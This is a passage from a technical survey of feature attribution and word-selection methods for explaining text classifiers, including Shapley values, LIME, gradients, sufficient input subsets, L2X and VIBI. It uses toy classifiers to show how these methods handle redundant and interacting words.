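Gradients need a classifier that is also defined when a word is partly present. Let a and b take any value from 0 to 1, and let a network compute

- EITHER = min(1, a + b)
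- BOTH = max(0, a + b − 1)
- EXACTLY ONE = EITHER − BOTH.

When a and b are both 1, a small change in either leaves EITHER at 1, so its gradient is 0. BOTH has a slope of 1 and EXACTLY ONE a slope of −1. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by an input of 1, so its scores match leave-one-out. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the same network as EITHER to show that deletion and gradients both wrongly give the two words scores of 0. Either word alone brings the output to its maximum, and the two together push the network well into the flat region.

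Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero raises a and b together from 0 to 1. EITHER rises in the first half of the path and is flat in the second, so each word gets ½. BOTH is flat in the first half and rises in the second, so each word again gets ½. For EXACTLY ONE, the two halves cancel and each word gets 0.

#### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to score the inputs of a classifier, under the name SHAP. Imagine adding the n words of a text one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the output changes when word j is added. The Shapley value of word j is the average of this change over all possible orders:

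φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ].

Here S runs over all sets of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before j.

With EITHER, the word that comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each gets ½. With BOTH, the first word adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets ½ again. With EXACTLY ONE, the first word adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so each gets 0. The ignored words never change the output, so they don't affect these scores.

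A 30-word review has about a billion subsets, so software estimates Shapley values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's weighted regression would return exact Shapley values, given all versions of the text, if the weight of a version with k of the n words were

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In a six-word text, a version with one word and a version with five words both get a weight of 1/6, and a version with three words gets 1/36. The empty text and the full text get infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the classifier on both. LIME's own kernel gives nearly empty versions hardly any weight.

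#### LIME

By the formula of Mardaoui and Garreau, LIME gives each word in a product of p words a score of

(αₚ − αₚ₊₁) / (α₁ − α₂)

above the words outside it. This is 1 for a single word, and 0.5 for a pair with a very wide kernel. At the default width, αₚ in a long text is the average of uᵖ × exp(−8(1 − √u)²), where u is the share of words that survive and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Numerical integration gives α₁ = 0.354, α₂ = 0.270 and α₃ = 0.217, so a pair gets about 0.63. (In the six-word review it was about 0.68.)

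LIME's scores are linear in the classifier, so they can be calculated term by term. EITHER is a + b − ab, which gives each word 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. BOTH is ab, which gives each word 0.63. EXACTLY ONE is a + b − 2ab, which gives each word 1 − 2 × 0.63, or −0.27 using the unrounded value of 0.63. Mardaoui and Garreau do not print these values, but they follow from the formula.

Each entry in the table is the score of either word:

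| Method | EITHER | BOTH | EXACTLY ONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LIME, default kernel | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.27 |

### One formula behind the table

Every row of the table follows the same pattern. Let e be the effect of a word on its own, f(a only) − f(neither), and let I be the interaction term. For two words, each method returns

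score = e + c × I,

and the methods differ only in the constant c. It is 1 for leave-one-out and for gradient × input, ½ for integrated gradients, the Shapley value and LIME with a very wide kernel, and about 0.63 for LIME at its default width. EITHER has e = 1 and I = −1, BOTH has e = 0 and I = 1, and EXACTLY ONE has e = 1 and I = −2.

Methods with c = 1 measure the effect of a single step away from the full text. They give overlapping words a score of zero, the same as irrelevant words. Methods with c = ½ average over texts with and without the other word. They give overlapping and cooperating words the same share of the credit. LIME at its default width falls between the two because its kernel gives more weight to versions close to the original.

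Averaging can also hide words that affect the output. The two words in EXACTLY ONE, such as "not" and "bad", each get a Shapley value of 0, so a reader would think the classifier ignores them, although deleting either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out detects this effect and gives each word a score of −1. An L2 norm of the gradient drops the sign, so EXACTLY ONE looks the same as BOTH.

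With three or more words, too, each of k words gets a Shapley value of 1/k whether any one of them is enough or all of them are necessary. LIME with a very wide kernel gives each word 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)) in both cases. For two words, this happens to equal the Shapley value, but for three it is 0.30 instead of 0.33.

### Why word scores cannot reveal an interaction

At its default width, LIME gives each of the three toy classifiers a different score, but a reader cannot work out the kind of interaction from the scores alone.

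For any text, classifier and method in the table, we can build a second classifier that gets the same scores but has no interactions between words. It starts from a constant and adds each word's score from the first classifier whenever that word is present. The scores match because every method in the table returns the exact terms of an additive classifier (for LIME, ignoring the tiny effect of the ridge penalty). For example, scores of 0.37 for "superb" and "wonderful" in a review could come from EITHER, or from a classifier in which each word separately adds 0.37.

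The ½, ½ and 0 in the table also follow from two properties that most people would want a method to have. Words with identical roles should get equal scores, and the scores should sum to the change in output between an empty text and the full one. That change is 1 for EITHER, 1 for BOTH and 0 for EXACTLY ONE. Any method with both properties must give each of the two words half the change, so EITHER and BOTH get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues present both properties as reasons to choose integrated gradients, and the Shapley value has them too.

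Lundberg and Lee combine the second property, which they call local accuracy, with two other conditions to get a stronger result. Missingness means that a word absent from the text scores 0. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. This is a good argument for Shapley values among methods that give one number per word, but it doesn't address interactions, because the proof covers only additive explanations.

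Leave-one-out scores can give evidence of interactions between words because they need not sum to the total change. They sum to 0 in EITHER, where the total change is 1, to 2 in BOTH, where it is also 1, and to −2 in EXACTLY ONE, where it is 0. For two words, the sum minus the total change equals the interaction term, which is −1, +1 and −2 in these cases. In a longer text, a large difference still shows that the words are not independent, but a small one proves little because positive and negative interactions can cancel. Methods that force the scores to sum to the total change remove this evidence.

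### How a ranking repeats evidence

A reader usually sees only the few highest-scoring words. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to a review's logit if the review contains at least one of "superb", "wonderful" and "brilliant", and another 0.1 if it contains "gripping". In a review that contains all four words, they add 1.1 in total.

Each synonym has a Shapley value of 1/3, and "gripping" has a value of 0.1. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers if the network computes min(1, a + b + c) for the synonyms. LIME at its default width gives each synonym about 0.17. All three methods rank the synonyms above "gripping", so a two-word explanation would contain two synonyms. Together they account for 1.0 of the logit, while "superb" and "gripping" would account for the full 1.1.

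Each score in this list correctly describes a word's average effect over texts that include some where the other synonyms are missing. But the reader sees all the words at once, and the ranking doesn't penalize a word for repeating evidence from a higher-ranked one. To do that, a method would have to score the second word given that the first is already in the explanation, as methods for choosing sets of words do. Symmetry makes the repetition worse, because words with identical roles must get equal scores and so end up next to each other in the ranking.

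Leave-one-out avoids the repetition by giving all three synonyms a score of 0, but this is hardly an improvement. The only word with a positive score is "gripping", which accounts for a small fraction of the output.

Repetition can also make the strongest evidence in a review rank below a minor word. If the review contained eleven synonyms instead of three, the Shapley value of each would be 1/11, which is less than the 0.1 for "gripping".

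#### Networks that keep only the strongest word

How gradients score redundant words depends on how the network combines the evidence. The convolutional network that Arras and colleagues describe keeps only the largest value of each filter. Suppose that "superb" activates a filter with a strength of 1 and "wonderful" activates it with a strength of 0.9, and that the output is the larger value.

| Word | Leave-one-out | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
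|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| wonderful | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The gradient passes only through the larger value, so it gives all the credit to "superb". The explanation omits a word that could replace "superb" almost perfectly, which is the opposite problem from repetition. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a similar problem when a model outputs the smaller of two values. The Rescale rule in their method, DeepLIFT, gives all the credit to the smaller input, although both are relevant. They added a second rule, RevealCancel, to bring the scores in such cases closer to Shapley values.

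#### Redundancy that exists only in the corpus

The Shapley value can even give credit to a word that the classifier never uses. The formula needs an output for texts with missing words, and Lundberg and Lee define it as the classifier's expected output given the known words. Suppose that "Los" and "Angeles" always occur together in a corpus, and that a classifier outputs 1 if the text contains "Angeles" and 0 otherwise. If "Los" is the only known word, the text must also contain "Angeles", so the expected output is 1. The two words therefore get equal credit, even though the classifier ignores "Los".

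Deleting the missing words gives "Angeles" a score of 1 and "Los" a score of 0. Lundberg and Lee often simplify the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which also gives "Los" a score of 0. Two programs that both report Shapley values can therefore give different answers about whether the classifier uses a word.

### Attention weights and the softmax

The table leaves out attention weights because they don't depend on which of the three functions a network computes. Suppose an attention layer gives a weight of 0.45 to each of two word positions and 0.10 to the rest of the text. A placeholder with the same key replaces any missing word, so the weights never change. If each of the two words has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0, the layer outputs 0.45 × (a + b).

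Later layers can divide this by 0.45 to count how many of the two words are present. If x is the count, min(1, x) gives EITHER, max(0, x − 1) gives BOTH, and the first minus the second gives EXACTLY ONE. All three networks have weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. They differ only in the later layers, which do not affect the weights, as the formulas of Lopardo and colleagues show.

Attention can also create redundancy by itself. Keep the weights at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, but let the values be 2, 2 and 0, and let the layer's output be the logit:

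0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.10 × 0 = 1.8.

If we delete one of the two strong words, the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one, so they become 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and 0.10/0.55 = 0.18. The logit is then 0.82 × 2, or about 1.64. Leave-one-out therefore gives each strong word a score of only 0.16, but deleting both lowers the logit by the full 1.8. The interaction term is about −1.47. The redundancy appears because the remaining strong word takes over most of the deleted word's weight, not because any step in the network caps the amount of praise.

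Replacing the word with a placeholder that keeps its weight but has a value of 0 would lower the logit by 0.9 instead, and the two words would look independent. Whether they are redundant therefore depends on how we define removing a word.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect attention self-repair and show what it does to gradients. Let sⱼ be the attention weight of token j, let aⱼ be its score before the softmax, and let gⱼ be the derivative of the logit z with respect to sⱼ. The derivative with respect to the score is

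∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where k runs over the other tokens. Raising a token's score takes weight away from the others. If they would have contributed the same thing, the gain and the loss cancel. In the example, gⱼ is 2 for both strong words, so the only remaining term comes from the rest of the text, and the derivative is 0.45 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.09.

The gradient through the word's value is unaffected, but the part that would show why the network attended to the word disappears.

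### Evidence from trained networks

The toy examples prove that these faults can occur. The evidence so far on how often they matter in real networks comes from two quite different kinds of experiment.

#### Deleting the words with the lowest scores

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word and rescored the rest for as long as the network kept its prediction. They call this input reduction. If low scores identified irrelevant words, the words left at the end should be the ones that matter.

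They tried it on networks that answer questions about a paragraph, answer questions about a picture, or decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. They scored words by gradient × input, which selected the same words for deletion as leave-one-out. To find the shortest result, they also let the search choose among the five lowest-scoring words at each step.

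The reduced questions averaged 2.3 words, both for paragraphs and for pictures, and the reduced sentences averaged 1.5. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", one network gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered the reduced questions about paragraphs, their F1 score fell from 81 to 32. They also showed little preference for the reduced questions over questions with random words removed.

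Redundancy is one way to produce this result. Deleting one word changes another word's leave-one-out score by minus their interaction term. With EITHER, deleting one word raises the other's score from 0 to 1, and with BOTH, deleting one word lowers the other's score from 1 to 0. Feng and colleagues saw this kind of change in a question where "advertisement" went from the highest score to the lowest after they deleted a single low-scoring word. They call this second-order sensitivity, and they warn that a heatmap suggests a weighted sum of words even when the network computes something else.

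However, they mostly blame the networks for being overconfident. Nobody had trained these networks to be uncertain about fragments, so a network might stay confident when given only "did", even if that word is no evidence for its answer. To test this, they trained the networks further to be uncertain about reduced texts. The average length of the reduced texts rose to 5.0 words for questions about paragraphs, 2.9 for questions about pictures and 2.2 for sentences, with almost no change in accuracy on normal texts. People also did better on most of the new reduced texts. These results support their explanation, although two or three words were often still enough for a network to keep its answer.

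Another result from Feng and colleagues suggests that the data contain shortcuts. They gave 150 reduced sentences to a second network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction for 81.3 per cent of them. If the predictions came only from a quirk in how one network responds to fragments, the second would probably have agreed less often. They also mention earlier work which found that the second sentences in this dataset contain clues to the label by themselves. For some texts, the single remaining word may therefore be a real reason for the prediction, even if it looks absurd.

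Input reduction doesn't distinguish between these explanations. All three networks also predate BERT, so the lengths are weak evidence about current models. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, which suggests that the problem was not limited to tasks with two inputs.

#### Self-repair in language models

More recent evidence comes from removing parts of a language model instead of words from its input. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when they removed an attention head, other parts of the model often made up for some of the loss. This happened in several models and across the whole range of their training text. Part of the compensation comes from layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size.

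Suppose that two components each add 2 to the first entry of a vector whose second entry is 3. The vector is (4, 3), its length is 5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives a first entry of 0.80. Removing one component leaves (2, 3), and the first entry becomes 0.55 after rescaling. The loss is 0.25, whereas the component's share of the original 0.80 was 0.40. The rescaling has enlarged everything that remained. (Real layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which the example ignores.)

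Edin and colleagues looked for the softmax version in seven open language models with one to nine billion parameters. They selected sets of attention weights that strongly affected the output, and counted a case of self-repair when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and almost the same effect per unit of weight. They found such cases in every text, averaging 65 to 1,200 per text depending on the model and dataset. The counts are high partly because every head in every layer produces a set of weights for every token. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary.

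The better evidence is that when they suppressed the two largest attention scores together in these cases, the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the effects of suppressing each one separately. They had chosen the cases to meet the condition that should produce this result, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour depends on it. The result also concerns positions inside the network, which may contain information from several words, so redundant positions need not correspond to synonyms in the text.

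#### Changing the gradient to allow for interactions

Edin and colleagues use these findings in Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that runs the model normally and changes three steps in the backward pass.

- At the softmax, GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and computes the gradient from the flatter weights that result. In the example above, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 become about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.19. The derivative of 0.09 rises to 0.15, apart from a constant factor that is the same for all tokens.
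- At layer normalization, GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant, so a component doesn't lose credit because the rescaling would compensate for its removal.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, GIM divides the gradient by 2.

Dividing by 2 corrects a fault visible in the table. When BOTH is written as a × b, gradient × input gives each word 1, so the scores sum to twice the actual change. Edin and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies an input X = 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results to get 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the output by 180, but gradient × input estimates 360. Halving that estimate gives the correct total, and halving the scores in BOTH gives each word ½, the same as the Shapley value.

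One test of the word scores replaced the highest-scoring tokens one after another and measured the average share of the output lost. On film reviews with LLaMA-3.2 1B, this share was 0.71 for GIM, 0.34 for gradient × input and 0.28 for integrated gradients. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies the backward pass, reached 0.69 and beat GIM for several other combinations of model and dataset.

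The softmax adjustment contributed little to these results. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, leaving it out lowered the measure by 0.01 to 0.04 across six datasets, compared with 0.07 to 0.34 for the change to layer normalization and 0.09 to 0.24 for the division by 2. For some other models, GIM did better without the softmax adjustment. Softmax redistribution is real, but in these tests it distorted word scores much less than the other two interactions did.

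GIM still gives one number per token, so it cannot distinguish EITHER from BOTH any better than other word scores can. But GIM tries to estimate the effect of changing one thing when related things change with it, while an ordinary gradient estimates the effect of changing that thing alone. Edin and colleagues call their softmax adjustment a naive solution because it assumes that every change affects all the interacting attention scores.

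### Is it wrong to list both synonyms?

One could argue that listing redundant words is not a flaw. If a classifier uses both "superb" and "wonderful", an explanation that lists both is faithful, and one that lists only "superb" omits part of what the classifier did.

Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl that supports this reply. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Preventing one shot at a time makes both soldiers look innocent, but both are clearly responsible. By the same reasoning, the 0 that leave-one-out gives each word in EITHER is misleading, and the ½ is better. An auditor would also have a practical reason to want both words listed, because a list with only "superb" might lead them to expect a different label for a review without it.

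But it is not always clear whether a classifier uses both words. A network that computes min(1, a + b) uses both, adding their evidence before capping the total. A network that computes max(a, b) passes on only the larger value. For texts in which each word is either present or absent, the two networks give identical outputs. LIME, leave-one-out and the Shapley value use only those outputs, so they give identical scores for both networks. If "superb" is slightly stronger, "wonderful" would affect the second network's output only if "superb" were missing. Its score of nearly ½ is accurate as an average over possible texts, but it doesn't describe how the network processed this text.

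The right answer therefore depends on the question. Edin and colleagues say the same about their own method. They recommend estimating the joint effect if a change would alter several interacting parts, and the individual effect otherwise. Listing both synonyms is right for a reader who wants to know which words the classifier counts as praise, but it uses up space for a reader who has room for only five words and wants to know what different kinds of evidence the classifier found.

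The defence works less well for a reader who wants to change the decision. Suppose a spam filter blocks a shop's newsletter, and the explanation gives "free" and "winner" a score of ½ each. The shop has to remove both words if the filter blocks emails containing either one, but only one word if the filter blocks only emails containing both. Each word's Shapley value is the same in both cases, so the list correctly shows which words matter but not whether removing one is enough.

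## Choosing a small set of words instead of ranking them

The shop whose newsletter the spam filter blocks needs to know which combinations of words are enough to trigger the filter. Some explanation methods search for such combinations directly instead of scoring each word. They look for a sufficient set, a short set of words that keeps the prediction when all other words are removed or masked. The classifier runs on the whole set at once, so a word counts only for what it adds to the words already chosen.

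### Adding one word at a time

Even a short review has too many possible sets of words to try them all. The simplest shortcut is greedy selection, which starts with no words, adds whichever word raises the output most, and repeats until no remaining word raises it.

On EITHER, the output for the empty text is 0. Adding "superb" raises it to 1, and adding "wonderful" would raise it no further, so the search stops with one word. Greedy selection also skips redundant words in the review where one or more of "superb", "wonderful" and "brilliant" adds 1 to the logit and "gripping" adds 0.1. It picks one of the three synonyms and then "gripping", because the other two synonyms would no longer raise the logit.

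Greedy selection handles EXACTLY ONE badly. The text contains both "not" and "bad", so the output is 0. If greedy selection maximizes the output, it adds "not", reaches 1 and stops, although the full text gives 0. If its target is 0, it selects no words, because the empty text also gives 0.

An exhaustive search would return the empty set too, so that second result is not really the fault of greedy selection. A stricter test isolates the fault. Keep the chosen words, toss a coin for each of the others to decide whether it stays, and measure how often the output is still 0:

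| Words kept for certain | Share of texts with output 0 |
|---|---|
| none | ½ |
| not | ½ |
| bad | ½ |
| not, bad | 1 |

The pair "not" and "bad" passes every time, but each word alone does no better than an irrelevant word such as "film". A search that adds one word at a time therefore gives no basis for choosing either one first.

Starting from the full text and removing words avoids this. Removing the irrelevant words leaves the share at 1, while removing "not" or "bad" lowers it to ½, so both stay until the end.

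### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use backward selection. They mask a word by replacing its embedding with the average embedding of the vocabulary. Given a threshold τ for the classifier's output, they look for a collection of sets that share no words and meet three conditions:

- each set keeps the output at τ or above with everything else masked
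- no smaller set inside it does so
- the words outside all the sets, taken together, fall short of τ.

The algorithm masks words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal leaves the output highest, until every word is masked. It then restores words in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold τ, and the restored words form the first set. It masks that set permanently and repeats the search on the remaining words until they can no longer bring the output to τ. Masking every word before building a set matters because the output can fall below τ and later recover. On one image of a handwritten digit, stopping when the output first fell below τ would have produced a needlessly large set.

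The method returns two sets of one word each for EITHER and one set of two words for BOTH. Averaged scores such as the Shapley value give each word ½ in both cases. Carter and colleagues prove more general versions of these results, in which the classifier takes the largest or the smallest of several scores. The method also recovers the rule of the small decision tree that Mardaoui and Garreau explained with LIME, returning "food" as one set and "about" with "everything" as the other. For EXACTLY ONE it returns nothing, because the fully masked text already gives the same answer. Carter and colleagues argue that it is hard to say which words are responsible for such a default decision.

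They tested the method on an LSTM that predicts how highly a beer review rates the aroma, with τ = 0.85. To compare it with word scores, they also built sufficient sets by adding words in the order given by each score:

| Order of words | Median length (% of review) | Longest (% of review) |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| LIME | 7.2 | 84.0 |
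| Integrated gradients | 7.7 | 89.7 |

Backward selection was bound to do well in this comparison because it optimises the quantity being measured. The comparison also disadvantaged the other methods. Carter and colleagues ranked words by the L1 norm of their integrated gradients, which drops the sign, so words that count against the prediction can come near the top. LIME deleted words, although the test masked them. Backward selection did only slightly better than masking one word at a time, which suggests that interactions mattered less in these reviews than the figures for LIME and integrated gradients imply.

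Synonyms can also survive selection. The sets that Carter and colleagues print include "wonderful amazing", "smell amazing wonderful" and even "amazing amazing". In EITHER one synonym is enough, but in the LSTM one "amazing" evidently fell short of the 0.85 threshold, so the set needed another. Selection removes only words that aren't needed to reach the threshold, so it can leave repetition in place.

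Finding the first set in a 231-word review by backward selection takes 231 + 230 + … + 1 = 26,796 runs of the classifier, although many can run in parallel. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would take about two million runs, which is impractical for a large language model. Treating sentences as units reduces the number, so a text of 100 sentences takes 5,050 runs. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) extended the three conditions from LSTMs to pre-trained language models.

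### Words that argue against the prediction

Suppose "superb" adds 2 to a review's logit, "gripping" adds 1 and "dull" subtracts 1.5, and the classifier predicts positive when the total is above zero. Carter and colleagues' method can return "superb" and "gripping" as separate sufficient sets, even though "gripping" alone would not outweigh "dull", which is also in the review.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) object to the method on these grounds in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*. They require a sufficient set to preserve the prediction while all the opposing evidence stays in place, so only "superb" qualifies. They also look for necessary features, which are those that change the prediction when switched off individually.

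Their method is for convolutional networks that keep only each filter's largest value. Each of these values comes from one short phrase, so switching off a phrase means setting the values that it supplied to zero. They score the phrases with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the parts of the network layer by layer, and then remove supporting phrases from the weakest upwards until the prediction changes. (The printed pseudocode restores each phrase before testing the next, which would discard both words in EITHER, and its loop for necessary phrases never starts. This account follows their definitions.)

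Necessity adds information that sufficient sets lack. With single words as features and Carter and colleagues' version of sufficiency, the toy classifiers give:

| Classifier | Smallest sufficient sets | Necessary words |
|---|---|---|
| EITHER | {a} and {b} | none |
| BOTH | {a, b} | a, b |
| EXACTLY ONE | the empty set | a, b |

When a set of words is sufficient for a prediction but no word is necessary, this suggests that other words in the text support the same prediction. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's network classified "How tall is the building?" as a question asking for a number. "How tall" was sufficient for that prediction, but no phrase was necessary. In "soggy and not good", "not good" was both sufficient and necessary for the negative prediction.

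The sets also exposed a mistake in which the network classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, with "not" as a necessary word. Without "not", it predicted positive and relied on "very realistic". Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze attribute the mistake to the small training set of 2,250 sentences. They give examples like these but don't measure how reliable the sets are over a whole collection.

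### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME with Anchors in 2018. Bodria and colleagues list it among rule-based methods, because its result reads as a rule: if a text contains these words, the classifier will almost always make this prediction. The precision of a set A is

precision(A) = P(same prediction | the words in A stay and the others vary at random),

and A is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. Among the sets that qualify, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage, the share of texts to which the rule applies. Adding a word can only reduce coverage, so this favours short rules.

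The coin-toss test above measures precision. "Superb" alone has a precision of 1 in EITHER, so adding a synonym would narrow the rule without improving it. In EXACTLY ONE, the two words together are an anchor, but neither is one alone. Anchors builds rules one word at a time but keeps several candidates at each step. This makes the greedy mistake less likely but still possible, because in a long review "not" and "bad" each start out no better than dozens of irrelevant words.

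Precision also depends on how the other words vary. If the classifier gives the same answer for 96 per cent of all altered texts, the empty rule, which fixes no words, already passes a threshold of 0.95. If the alterations rarely change "bad", "not" can pass by itself, although the prediction depends on both words.

### Training a network to choose

The methods so far search afresh for every text. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, which shares its title with Mihaila's later paper, train a network to choose words instead. Their method, L2X, maximises the mutual information between the chosen words and the classifier's output, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

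maximise I(X_S; Y), where S contains k words.

Chen and colleagues prove that the best set of words X_S for a given text is the one that minimizes the average of log(1 / P(Y | X_S)), where Y is the classifier's output. This average measures the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing the chosen words. For coin-toss texts and base-2 logarithms, "superb" leaves 0 bits of uncertainty in EITHER. In EXACTLY ONE, "not" or "bad" alone leaves 1 bit, the same as choosing no words, and the pair leaves 0.

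Nobody can calculate P(Y | X_S) for real reviews, so L2X trains two networks together. A selector gives each word a weight and draws k words according to the weights. A predictor receives only those words and is trained to reproduce the classifier's output. The better it does this, the higher the estimate of mutual information, though the estimate never exceeds the true value. Each word is either drawn or not, which blocks backpropagation, so during training L2X multiplies the embeddings by values that are close to 0 or 1 but vary smoothly. Once trained, the selector picks the k words with the largest weights in a single pass.

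This final step ranks words by weight, but the weights come from training on whole sets of words. The selector can therefore give "wonderful" a low weight when "superb" is present, whereas the Shapley value must give equal scores to words with identical roles.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) cautions that the mutual-information interpretation of L2X holds only if the classifier outputs the true class probabilities given the text and the predictor outputs the true probabilities given the chosen words. Otherwise, L2X finds the words from which one particular predictor can best match the classifier's output.

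Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a version of exclusive-or in which the label depends on the product of two random numbers. L2X did as well as SHAP and DeepLIFT, and all three did better than the other methods tested. SHAP's result is surprising because Shapley values for EXACTLY ONE are 0. It probably did well because setting either number to zero makes the product zero, so with a baseline of zero the task resembles BOTH, for which Shapley values are not 0.

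Chen and colleagues used L2X to choose ten words from each film review, out of an average of 231, and gave only those words to the original convolutional network. The network made the same prediction as on the full review in over 90 per cent of cases. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network in 84.4 per cent of reviews, slightly more than people who saw the full text. These figures are for L2X alone, so they don't show how much better it is than taking the ten words with the highest gradient scores.

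#### Charging for information

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, set out to remove redundancy explicitly. Their method, VIBI, maximises

I(t; y) − β × I(x; t),

where x is the text, t the chosen words and y the classifier's output. The first term rewards words that reveal the output. The second charges for information about the text, at a price of β. With β = 0 the method reduces to L2X. Bang and colleagues imagine a review that uses "great" repeatedly and compare two explanations, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking". Both have two words, but they argue that the second term favours the less repetitive one.

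The formula that VIBI actually optimises gives little support for that argument. Because I(x; t) is intractable, VIBI replaces it with a penalty on how far the selector's probabilities for the word positions depart from a fixed prior. If the prior treats all positions alike, the penalty depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which words occupy the positions. "Great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" can therefore receive the same penalty. Any preference for the second must come from the first term, which L2X already has.

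The results fit this reading. With five words from each film review, VIBI's predictor matched an LSTM classifier on 74.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 73.8 for L2X and 75.6 for LIME's surrogate. People who saw only the five words and had to guess whether the LSTM's output was positive, negative or neutral were right 44.7 per cent of the time with VIBI, 35.6 with L2X and 33.8 with LIME. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, so VIBI's advantage with people is noticeable, but people could infer little from five words with any of the methods.

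Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, use the same kind of objective to build a classifier that explains itself. One network selects sentences, and another makes the prediction from those sentences alone. Nothing outside the selection can affect the second network directly, which is a stronger guarantee than an explanation of an existing classifier can provide. However, such models tend to be less accurate than those that use the whole text. The prior sets how sparse the selection should be, so a developer can trade length against accuracy.

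### Several sets can be sufficient

If a search stops at "superb" because that word alone is enough for the prediction, a reader may conclude that the prediction depends on it. But if "wonderful" is also in the text and would also be enough, deleting "superb" changes nothing. L2X and VIBI show only one set of words per text, so the reader doesn't see that another word would be enough. Leave-one-out at least shows that no single deletion changes the prediction.

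Carter and colleagues' collection reveals only part of the backup evidence because its sets cannot share words. Suppose a spam filter blocks any email that contains at least two of "free", "winner" and "prize". The method finds one pair, say "free" and "winner", then stops because "prize" alone is not enough. The result looks the same as for BOTH, so the shop might remove "free" and expect the email to get through. The filter would still block it because of "winner" and "prize". If any five of ten words were enough, there would be 252 smallest sufficient sets, and the collection would show two of them. Carter and colleagues chose sets without shared words to keep the search feasible and the output readable.

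Training can also make a selector include redundant words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes selectors trained against an adversary, a network trained to predict the class from the words left out. In EITHER, the adversary could predict the class if either word were left out, so the selector has to include both. The explanation is then complete but again lists both synonyms. No single set can satisfy both a reader who wants the shortest sufficient evidence and one who wants all of it.

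### How long should the set be?

Chen and colleagues let the user choose k. If k is 1, BOTH has no adequate explanation. If k is 5, one word is enough to explain EITHER, and L2X's objective doesn't depend on what fills the other four places. These may hold synonyms or irrelevant words, and the display doesn't distinguish them from the word that was enough. Bang and colleagues saw something similar with images of digits. As they raised k, VIBI selected new features of the digit but also tended to select patches next to those it had already chosen.

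A threshold τ lets the number of words vary from text to text, but its value is just as arbitrary. If one occurrence of "amazing" gives an output of 0.80 and two give 0.90, then τ = 0.75 yields one word and τ = 0.85 yields two for the same classifier and review. It is sensible to try several thresholds and report which words remain in the set at every one.

### When the choice gives away the answer

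Trained selectors have a further weakness, known as label leakage. The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the classifier's prediction and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might pick "film" from every review that the classifier labels positive and "with" from every review that it labels negative. The predictor could then learn this code and reproduce every prediction, even though neither word influenced the classifier. Training rewards this code as much as choosing the words that did influence the classifier. Some designs make leakage easier, such as one in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* whose selector first predicts the class and then uses that prediction to choose words.

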